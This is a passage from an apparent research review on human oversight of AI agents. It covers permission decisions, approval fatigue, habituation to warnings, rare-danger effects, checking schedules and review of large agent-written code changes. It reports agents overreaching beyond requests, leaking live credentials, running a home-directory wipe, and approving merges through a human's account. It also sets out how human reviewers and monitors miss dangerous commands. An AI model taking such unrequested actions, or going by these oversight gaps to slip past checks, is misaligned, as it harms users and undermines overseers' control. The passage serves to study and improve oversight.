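Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, separated noticing a mismatch from acting on it. They had about 200 people decide which personal data an agent could share with its tools, across tasks such as booking travel and managing taxes. In a quarter of the permission questions, the agent also requested data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen. Participants also picked out the data that they thought a task required, so the researchers could compare their beliefs with their permissions:

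| | People thought the task needed the data | People thought it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The task needed the data | Shared 89% | Shared 67% |
| The task didn't need the data | Shared 78% | Shared 38% |

People who mistook unneeded data for necessary data shared it about twice as often as people who recognised it as unneeded. Telling people that the data is unneeded might therefore prevent much of this sharing. But people also shared 38% of the data they had correctly recognised as unneeded, and a clearer description would probably do little to prevent this.

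Participants' decisions also depended on how private the data was. They withheld social security numbers 46.3% of the time when a task needed them, but overshared the name of a work chat space in 88.9% of cases. Both are errors if the standard is what the task needs, but they make more sense as judgements about how much a disclosure could hurt. No participant gave the appropriate permission for every item, although the researchers judged this by their own list of what each tool required.

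### Rules that put off the decision

In Yan's study, setting rules in advance was associated with worse protection, although it might seem a good way to avoid being won over by a helpful-looking extra. The rules group blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap from the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

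Most rules postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every private-information action in the day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" there too. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. When the prompts appeared, people approved two thirds of them. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 and "allow" rules had let through 15.

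Approval rates at the prompts are hard to compare between groups, because the most cautious people had blocked some actions with "never" and so got no prompts for them. But even with those automatic blocks counted as refusals, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in the group that wrote rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan doesn't know why, but people who have just written rules may feel that the limits are already in place.

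The comparison has weaknesses. Of the 35 people in the rules group, 19 were recruited directly into it after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them (25.0 points less overreach blocked than in the first group), but that left only 16 people in the group. The randomised groups were also unequal, with 34, 44 and 16 people. If each group was equally likely, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 500 times. More people may therefore have abandoned the rules version, and those who stayed may not be typical. The study has a single author, and its participants risked no money or data of their own. Everyone saw plain descriptions, so the study shows how people handle a known consequence but not whether they would have done better or worse with the raw tool calls.

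### Whether approving a useful extra is a mistake

A good objection to scoring such approvals as errors is that an approval prompt exists so that a user can agree to something the original request didn't cover. If the assistant proposes $12 of travel insurance and the traveller says yes, the purchase is authorised, and only the traveller can say whether it was worth $12. On this view, the assistant behaved well by asking, the traveller got something they wanted, and a researcher who scores the approval as an error puts the wording of the task above the wishes of the person who set it.

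The reply is convincing for the phone call and, for many people, the insurance. It is weaker where someone approves an action without noticing that it is an extra, or approves a kind of action they had ruled out minutes earlier. An approval alone doesn't show which of these happened. Asking people afterwards would help. Yan's last screen did this for each action that had run, with the options "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" and "Not sure", but the paper doesn't report the answers.

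A more generous scoring would count the call, the insurance and the lounge pass as welcome. That leaves four actions that delete a record, open private data or publish the user's location. The first group approved these in 43 of 136 cases (32%), compared with 40% for all seven actions. The rules group still approved them more often, in 64 of 106 cases (60%). Even with this scoring, a substantial number of the approvals are ones that many users would regret.

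Lim and Neo (2026) separate the same two questions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They describe overeager agents as ones that pursue the user's goal by means a reasonable user wouldn't expect. They had a language model score each run from 1 to 10 on how far the agent went beyond its mandate, and again on how serious the consequences were. Other automatic judges marked verdicts as "tough calls" when an action lay close to the boundary. On these two scales, the call to the airport would be a departure from the task with almost no consequence.

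*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a test for programs that check the actions of computer-using agents, sorts actions into "allowed", "unrelated" and "unsafe". An unrelated action doesn't advance the user's goal but creates no material risk. An unsafe one has a consequential side effect beyond what the task requires, such as destroying data or creating an external commitment. Buying the lounge pass would probably count as unsafe because it spends money. That seems harsh for $25, but these definitions treat every unrequested commitment alike.

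For approvals, it would make sense to report harmful actions and harmless extras separately. A statement of consequences gives people most of what they need to recognise harm, but to recognise an extra they also need to remember the request and know its limits. In the ledger study, the two richer displays showed those limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of agents. If the prompt spells out what the agent may do, the agent only has to match its actions to that text instead of inferring the limits. The same probably holds for human reviewers. People rarely state the limits of ordinary requests, so reviewers may do worse in practice than in experiments that supply them.

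Estimates of how often agents overreach depend heavily on the situation. *SNARE* (2026) builds scenarios to provoke overreach in coding agents, and the agents overreached in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one data-migration task, all four of the agents shown leaked live login details. Lim and Neo started from 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one as the user. Roughly 70% of runs got the lowest possible score for overeagerness, but the specific behaviour they were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and the scenario.

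### How far trained annotators agree

If careful people with full information disagree about whether an action is acceptable, nobody can expect a busy user to match the "correct" answer every time. Research on agent safety offers a rough check on whether they do disagree, because its test sets depend on people labelling what agents did.

Trained annotators agree fairly well about whether an agent's actions are safe. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators used written definitions to judge the safety of 84 actions. They were unanimous on 70, and pairs of them agreed 88.9% of the time on average. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had respected its stated limits throughout a four-turn session, and agreed on 128 of 160 sessions (80%). Agreement was highest in *LPS-Bench* (2026), where two annotators disagreed on only 6 of 216 records. Those two had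 a safety criterion written for each case, so most of what counted as acceptable had been decided beforehand.

People agree much less about whether an agent is helpful than about whether its actions are risky. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that annotators gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for the agent's helpfulness. *Athena* (2024) found the same pattern, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes the difference to the lack of a shared definition of "helpful". This supports part of the reply about useful extras, since outsiders can label a deletion as dangerous with some confidence but are poor judges of whether someone else would welcome travel insurance.

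These figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the last step can be. Suppose that each case has one right answer and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 80% then means that each annotator is wrong about 11% of the time, and agreement of 88.9% means about 6%. If they make both kinds of error equally often, those rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.4 and 3.1, well above the 1.3 to 1.8 of Yan's participants, who had no training and no written definitions. These estimates are probably too high, because two annotators who make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

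The selection of cases raises agreement further. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, collected records of agents at work to test whether language models could recognise unsafe ones. Half of their 162 records came from ToolEmu, an earlier project in which a language model plays the part of an agent's tools. They changed or removed cases on which their annotators could hardly reach a consensus. On what remained, six experts averaged 89.4% on the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. That is less impressive than it looks. Since 63% of the records were unsafe, someone who called every record unsafe would score about 77%. (GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 72.3%.)

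Even among experts, the right answer depends partly on convention. Yuan and colleagues count a risky action as unsafe if the agent takes it without confirmation, even when the user specified it, while Yan accepts any action the task requires. In one *OSGuard* task, the user asks the agent to save some slides as `pre.pptx` on the desktop, where a file of that name already exists. The agent passes only if it keeps the old file and saves the new one separately. That is prudent, but plenty of users who ask for this want the old version replaced. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's best automatic checker scored 79.9% on the test, but they do not report how well people do on it or how often their annotators agreed.

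### What people say they look for

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners what makes them more or less willing to grant an agent's request. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions:

| Feature of the request | Response |
|---|---|
| It only reads | 98.1% more willing |
| The agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% more willing |
| The scope is clearly bounded | 81.3% more willing |
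| It deletes files | 69.2% less willing, 23.4% never |
| It doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less willing |
| It involves sensitive data | 61.7% never |
| It needs full control of the computer ("root" access) | 56.1% never |

Most of these features concern how much damage an action could do. Scope limits how far the damage can spread, and isolation limits what it can reach. Reversibility matters because a mistake that someone can undo does less lasting damage. One practitioner was wary of deletions, preferred to carry them out personally, and relied on backups and version history to recover from errors. Fit with the task is the only feature that bears directly on overreach, and a third of respondents didn't select it.

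People may not act on these principles when a prompt appears. In Yan's first group, 12 of 34 people let the assistant delete an old timesheet, even though the deletion was described as permanent. The same number accepted the $12 travel insurance. This is weak evidence about reversibility in general because it compares only one action of each kind, and software practitioners may take deletion more seriously than the public does.

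People prefer actions that only read, which feel safe because they can't damage a file, but these actions can still expose private data. The two read-only overreach actions opened bank transactions and private messages, and about a third of the first group allowed each. In the survey, 58.9% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The two groups differ, so these results don't prove that anyone breaks their own rule. They do suggest that people are more willing to allow an action if they think of it as read-only than if they think of it as private, and that the wording of a prompt may decide which they think about.

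Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. A prompt could do this by adding a few words to the consequence: "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass. This was not part of your request." The experiments Yan proposes, which vary the wording of actions, could test this label. The test would need to include actions that the task requires but the system wrongly labels as extras, because people might otherwise learn to refuse every action with the label.

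## Many approvals in a row

A label such as "This was not part of your request" can help only someone who reads it. People in Yan's study decided on at most 18 actions, and those in the ledger study decided on 12. A coding agent may ask its user to approve dozens or hundreds a day, and most are routine. Someone who judges one prompt well may judge the fiftieth less accurately.

### One dangerous command per session

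The largest experiment on this is in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of automatic review for Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

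The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), which makes their unsafe approval rate 86.4%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two objected, and the other cells follow from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

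Having a tester check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so they were worse at catching the commands that most needed a second check. Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% through.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

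Anthropic was promoting the classifier that did so well, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers refused. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 53% of participants ignored a warning and went on to a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In another study, 46% said they had ignored a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers working on their own computers would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though nobody has measured how many more.

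Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same at the fiftieth prompt as at the first.

No group in the study saw a statement of consequences, such as "Permanently delete 340 files." The results therefore show how people approve commands when asked repeatedly, but not whether such a statement would have led to fewer approvals.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. People weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

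### Why people approve 97% of prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions, but only 61% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. If two commands in a thousand are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only those two will approve 99.8% of them. The comparison with plans also may not show that people judge better when an agent explains in ordinary language what it intends to do. A plan involves choices about which people have preferences, so someone who rejects one may only want a change, whereas there is seldom anything to change in a command like `npm test`.

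People's choice of settings is better evidence that they tire of prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Commands run under these settings no longer produce prompts, so the 97% figure excludes them.

Clinicians' responses to safety alerts raise the same difficulty. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of software that warns when two medicines may interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the overall override rate is a poor measure of how often clinicians were wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing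 Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* gives several good reasons for an override, such as a duplicate alert or a known exception.

The tester study avoids this problem, because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous. If testers also denied 3% of harmless commands, the share of all prompts that ordinary users deny, their 13.6% denial rate for the dangerous command corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5, which indicates a strong tendency to approve.

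On the same assumption, d′ falls from about 0.9 early in a session to 0.2 after 50 prompts. But the testers may also have started to deny fewer harmless commands. If they had only become more lenient, with d′ still at 0.9, they would have gone from denying 3% of harmless commands to denying about 0.5%. Without knowing how often they denied harmless commands late in the session, we can't tell whether they stopped noticing danger or only needed stronger signs of it before they refused.

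### Getting used to warnings

People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Akhawe and Felt looked for it in 25.4 million security warnings that users of the Chrome and Firefox browsers saw in 2013. Many of the warnings concerned certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. The figures for Chrome's certificate warnings were:

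| Problem with the certificate | Share of these warnings | Users continued to the site | Time within which they clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Wrong website name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

People dismissed the most common warning fastest and most often, as habituation predicts, but other explanations also fit. An expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked the day before. Chrome also didn't remember exceptions, so anyone whose favourite site always produced the common warning had to dismiss it on every visit, and was probably right to do so.

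Akhawe and Felt also found that only 7.2% of Firefox users and 23.2% of Chrome users continued past a warning that a site contained malicious software. These warnings were almost always right, whereas certificate warnings often resulted from a mistake by the site's owner. The malware warnings also looked different, so accuracy may not be the only reason people heeded them. Still, approval prompts are like certificate warnings in that nearly all of them concern something harmless.

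Making a prompt harder to dismiss may not help much. Getting past a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome's users clicked through more often. People also rarely look for more detail. They opened the explanation in only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so few reviewers would see a description of consequences behind a "details" link.

Brain imaging offers a partial explanation. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the brain's response weakens when the same image appears again, including in areas that process vision. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an imaging study in which activity in the visual areas dropped significantly at the second exposure. It also cites a study in which the time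 people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread a familiar message. The danger with approval prompts is that the box looks the same each time while the command inside it changes.

People might habituate less to statements of consequences than to code and commands if they notice that "12 temporary files" has become "340 files, including 2 payment records". They might also stop reading the statements once the approval box becomes familiar. The display experiments in the earlier sections were too short to test this.

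### Staying alert

Attention can also decline because a task is long, even if nothing about it is annoying. The classic demonstration is Mackworth's 1948 clock test, prompted by concern about wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to report the rare steps that were twice the usual length. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

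*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in such experiments watch for brief signals, while someone who screens medical images can look at each one for as long as they like. An approval prompt also stays on the screen until the person answers, so a tired reviewer can still read it properly but has to make the effort.

Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes, so the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect tiredness, habituation or a growing belief that every command is safe. A break may help with tiredness, but it won't change someone's belief that the next command is almost certainly harmless.

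### When danger is rare

The belief that the next action is safe is usually correct, which makes the exceptions harder to catch. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched simulated X-ray images of baggage for forbidden objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of objects they missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

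*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the images contained a target with searches in which far fewer did, mostly 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity didn't change reliably (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in criterion, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

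This affects how the ledger study applies to ordinary work, because half of its requests were malicious. Suppose its volunteers had kept the same sensitivity but become lenient enough to deny only 3% of harmless requests, as Claude Code's users do. The ledger would still have helped, but they would have approved about 54% of the malicious requests with it and 73% with the short description, instead of 24% and 55%.

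In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) used a task closer to approving commands than image search is. People handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%, though each person received only about three at that rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because people become worse at catching attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. Users could likewise become worse at catching an agent's harmful actions as safer agents make those actions rarer.

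Feedback may strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in criterion when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. People who approve an agent's commands get a rough version of this feedback, because they usually see that nothing bad happens. The feedback is misleading when a command does harm they can't see, such as leaking a password, because it looks like another success.

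Many attempts to counter the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. Adding extra targets had more success. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in with these, each containing a T that the program pointed out after they answered. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. A block of 50 extra displays in the middle, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

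Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An agent's harness could likewise show an occasional fake dangerous command, much as Anthropic did with its testers. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, however, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the kind people had to find. Practice on fake deletions might therefore do little to help people catch leaked passwords. Planted prompts would also add interruptions, and people might start to assume that any alarming command is a test.

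### A thousand prompts

Suppose that an agent's user answers 1,000 prompts, of which 2 are dangerous. If the user denies 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, the expected results are:

- dangerous commands denied: 2 × 0.136 ≈ 0.27
- dangerous commands approved: 2 × 0.864 ≈ 1.73
- harmless commands denied: 998 × 0.03 ≈ 30
- share of denials that stop something dangerous: 0.27 / 30.2 ≈ 0.9%

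The chance that the user approves both dangerous commands is 0.864², or about 75%. Fewer than one denial in a hundred prevents any harm, so the user gets little evidence that careful reading is worthwhile. (Some of the other 30 denials may still be useful, because the user may simply have wanted something else.)

The same calculation for other reviewers shows how much depends on rarity:

| Rates taken from | Dangerous commands approved, out of 2 | Harmless commands denied, out of 998 | Share of denials that stop danger |
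|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, on average | 1.73 | 30 | 0.9% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.90 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Volunteers with the ledger | 0.48 | 141 | 1.1% |

The first two rows use the 3% figure from ordinary users. The last row assumes that the volunteers would stay as alert as they were in the study. Even then, about 99% of their denials would stop harmless work.

Better reviewing doesn't easily solve this problem. A reviewer who caught 89% of dangerous commands would have to deny fewer than one in 500 harmless commands for half of the denials to be correct. The more practical remedy is to stop asking about commands that are almost certainly safe, so that a larger share of the prompts concern dangerous ones.

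### Asking less often

Automatic review already reduces the number of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The remaining choice is when a person should still review an action.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check an agent's work as a scheduling problem. In their model, an agent works through a task in steps, and the person checks its progress at certain points. If something is wrong, the person goes back through the steps since the last check, finds the first mistake and explains how to correct it. The agent then redoes the work from that step on. Frequent checks take more of the person's time, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake.

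Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from then on is:

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)], summed over m from i + 1 to j

- C(j) is the time the check takes.
- P(i, j) is the chance that the agent gets every step from i + 1 to j right.
- V(j) is the expected remaining time from step j if the person makes all later checks at the best points. It is 0 once the person has verified the last step.
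- Q(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m.
- D(m) is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, K(m) the time to explain the correction, and R(m) the time for the agent to redo steps m to j.

A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the j that gives the smallest T for each i.

A two-step task shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10 (values from one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations), and explaining corrections takes no time. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a single check at the end takes 16.5 seconds on average, including repairs, while checking after each step takes 25.1. If the agent is right only 50% of the time, checking after each step is slightly faster (66.0 seconds against 67.5).

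Longer tasks follow the same pattern. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early mistakes, which took about 29% less time, while tasks with late mistakes took 4.5% longer.

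The experiment compared a few checks with one check, so it doesn't show how a few checks compare with a prompt for every action. The model also measures only time. In it, a check always reveals a mistake and the agent can redo the work, but the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and an agent can't undo a permanent deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest including factors besides time, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

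The earlier rule for when a statement is worth checking can be extended to approval prompts by adding the cost of wrong denials. A prompt is worth showing when

π × H × L > C + (1 − π) × F × W

where π is the chance that the command is dangerous, L is the loss if it runs, C is the time to answer, W is the cost of a wrong denial, and H and F are the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates. Take a loss of ten hours, an answer that takes 16 seconds, a wrong denial that costs a minute, and the rates from the thousand-prompt example. With 2 dangerous commands in 1,000, a prompt saves about 10 seconds on average and costs about 18. If one command in ten is dangerous, it saves about 8 minutes.

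Showing fewer prompts could also raise H. Suppose a classifier picks 20 of the 1,000 commands for a person to review, and the person catches 17% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did early in their sessions. That person would stop more dangerous commands than someone who reviews all 1,000 at the testers' average of 13.6%, if the classifier passes on more than 80% of the dangerous commands. If the person reviewing all 1,000 caught only 5%, the classifier would need to pass on only about 29%.

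When people have only a few actions to review, they also have time to use a better display, such as the ledger. At the median times from the ledger study, reviewing 20 actions with the ledger would take about 11 minutes, while judging 1,000 actions from short descriptions would take four and a half hours.

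## Long, complex or fast-moving items

Showing people fewer approval prompts can leave them more to check in each one. An agent that works alone for an hour may present a change of 900 lines, and someone who reviews nothing else that day can still miss an error on line 700. The best evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read a proposed change before merging it. This evidence is indirect because code reviewers mostly look for bugs, not for actions that nobody requested.

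### How size affects what reviewers find

The best-known limits on the size of a review come from the technology company Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months, ending in 2006. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. A blog post by Conley quotes a related finding that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

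SmartBear, which sells the review software that Cisco used, did the analysis. The measure, defects found per thousand lines, is also weak because nobody knew how many defects each change contained. A reviewer who finds 10 defects in 1,000 lines gets a lower rate than one who finds 3 in 100 lines (10 per thousand compared with 30), even if the first reviewer found every defect. The result on speed has the same problem, since a long change with few defects looks both quickly read and badly reviewed.

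An independent experiment avoided this by using code with known defects, most of them planted. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professionals, review one small change and two large ones to a text editor.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
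| Known defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 min | 23.9 min | 26.9 min |
| Time per line | 16 s | 3 s | 7 s |

(The last row comes from dividing the average times by the lines shown.)

Some defects are harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared how often people found one type, a function call with two values in the wrong order, in the small and large changes. In the small change, 38 of the 50 people found the swapped values (76%). Large change A contained two such swaps, and people found 35 of a possible 100 (35%). Shell commands allow the same mistake. Someone who means to restore a database with `cp backup.db live.db` but types `cp live.db backup.db` overwrites the backup instead.

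Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have affected the later reviews. It probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because people found about as many swaps when change A came last (18 of 50) as when it came second (17 of 50).

Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether people missed more in the large changes because there was too much to keep in mind or because they decided to read less carefully. A better display might help with the first problem, but the second also depends on how much the reviewer cares about the result. Of the 92 people who started, 37 gave up during one of the large reviews, and at an approval prompt the easiest way to give up is to click "yes".

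The number of lines in a code change is only a rough measure of how hard it is to review. People read change A more than twice as fast as change B and found the same share of defects in both. Much of A was existing code that had been moved, while B had more complicated logic.

### Where the error is

Readers can spot some defects only by combining information from several places. For example, one line of a script may change a variable, and a much later line may delete the folder that the variable names.

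Forty-five of the participants also took a test of working memory, which limits how many values people can track while reading a program. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that were spread over several places (rank correlation 0.24), but scores had almost no correlation with finding defects in one place (−0.01). Review time mattered more than working memory, since the people who spent longest on their reviews found the most defects.

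An error's position also affects whether reviewers find it, at least for some errors. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and reviewers were randomly assigned to one of two orders. One bug denied a discount to customers who should have received it. Of the 56 people who saw that file first, 34 found the bug (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last (36%). The other bug was a missing instruction to stop. It was found by 26 of the 50 people who saw its file first and 24 of the 56 who saw it last, a difference that could easily be chance.

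Of the 50 people who found exactly one of the two bugs, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. People also had the first file on screen for longer (8.6 minutes on average, against 6.1). Most didn't think a file's position had affected what they found.

The harmful part, `~/`, also came last in `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, the command that wiped most of a user's Mac. The worst item in a list of consequences could come last too.

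Data from real projects point in the same direction, though the effect is small. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and measured how often files in each position were involved in a later bug fix. The rate rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so files at the end may differ in other ways. The risk was lowest for changes to about ten files and higher for both smaller and larger ones, so smaller changes were not always safer.

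In the same data, reviewers gave each file less attention when a change included more files. Each extra file reduced the odds that they would comment on a given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would reduce the odds by about 60%.

Baum and colleagues tested whether rearranging a change so that related parts are together helps reviewers. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the orders the researchers expected to be better and 7.0 with the others, but individuals varied so much that this difference may be chance.

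### More code than people can read

Coding agents have made large reviews routine. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) report in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests in two months. Epoch AI examined Codex's own public code and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

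Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a start-up with three engineers that merged 786 pull requests in twelve weeks. A pull request of about median size had 922 changed lines, which would take nearly two hours to read at 500 lines an hour. In the last 2.7 weeks, the team merged 332 pull requests, not counting automatic updates. If all of them were that long, reading them at that speed would take about 610 hours, while three people working 40-hour weeks have about 320 hours in that period.

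The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. But for 71 of the 263 merges under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The records don't show whether Manji had read those changes or left the decision to the agent.

Estimates of how many agent-written changes get no human review vary widely:

- Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, which is the usual level for code written by people.
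- Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives 44.3% for 230 pull requests that projects merged in May and early June 2026.
- *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined two large collections, in which 79.3% and 49.0% of agents' pull requests went through without any outside comment or review.

The projects and definitions differ. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had run the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code; otherwise, it gets less. People can also read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures may be too high. But a recorded review may not involve a person. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), only AI reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that had a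 review.

Review times are equally hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects closed Codex's pull requests about ten times as fast as those written by people, but couldn't establish how closely anyone had read them. In Amplifying's data, the median time from opening to merging was 11 minutes for Codex and 25 for Claude Code. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would get through about 90 lines in 11 minutes. The trend may be the opposite inside companies. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a vendor, in which the median review took more than five times as long in teams that used AI heavily. These findings can both be true if some changes are merged almost unread while others wait for someone with time to read them.

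These figures don't measure accuracy, but they show that many reviewers can't be spending as much time on agents' changes as people in the experiments had. Even with that time, those people missed about two thirds of the defects in the large changes.

### Watching an agent act

Some agents show their work as it happens, and the person is supposed to keep up and step in if something looks wrong. If the agent acts every a seconds and checking an action takes r seconds, the person can check at most a/r of the actions. For an agent that acts every five seconds, a person working at the median times from the ledger study could check about 31% of actions from short descriptions (16.3 seconds each) and 15% with the ledger (33.2 seconds each).

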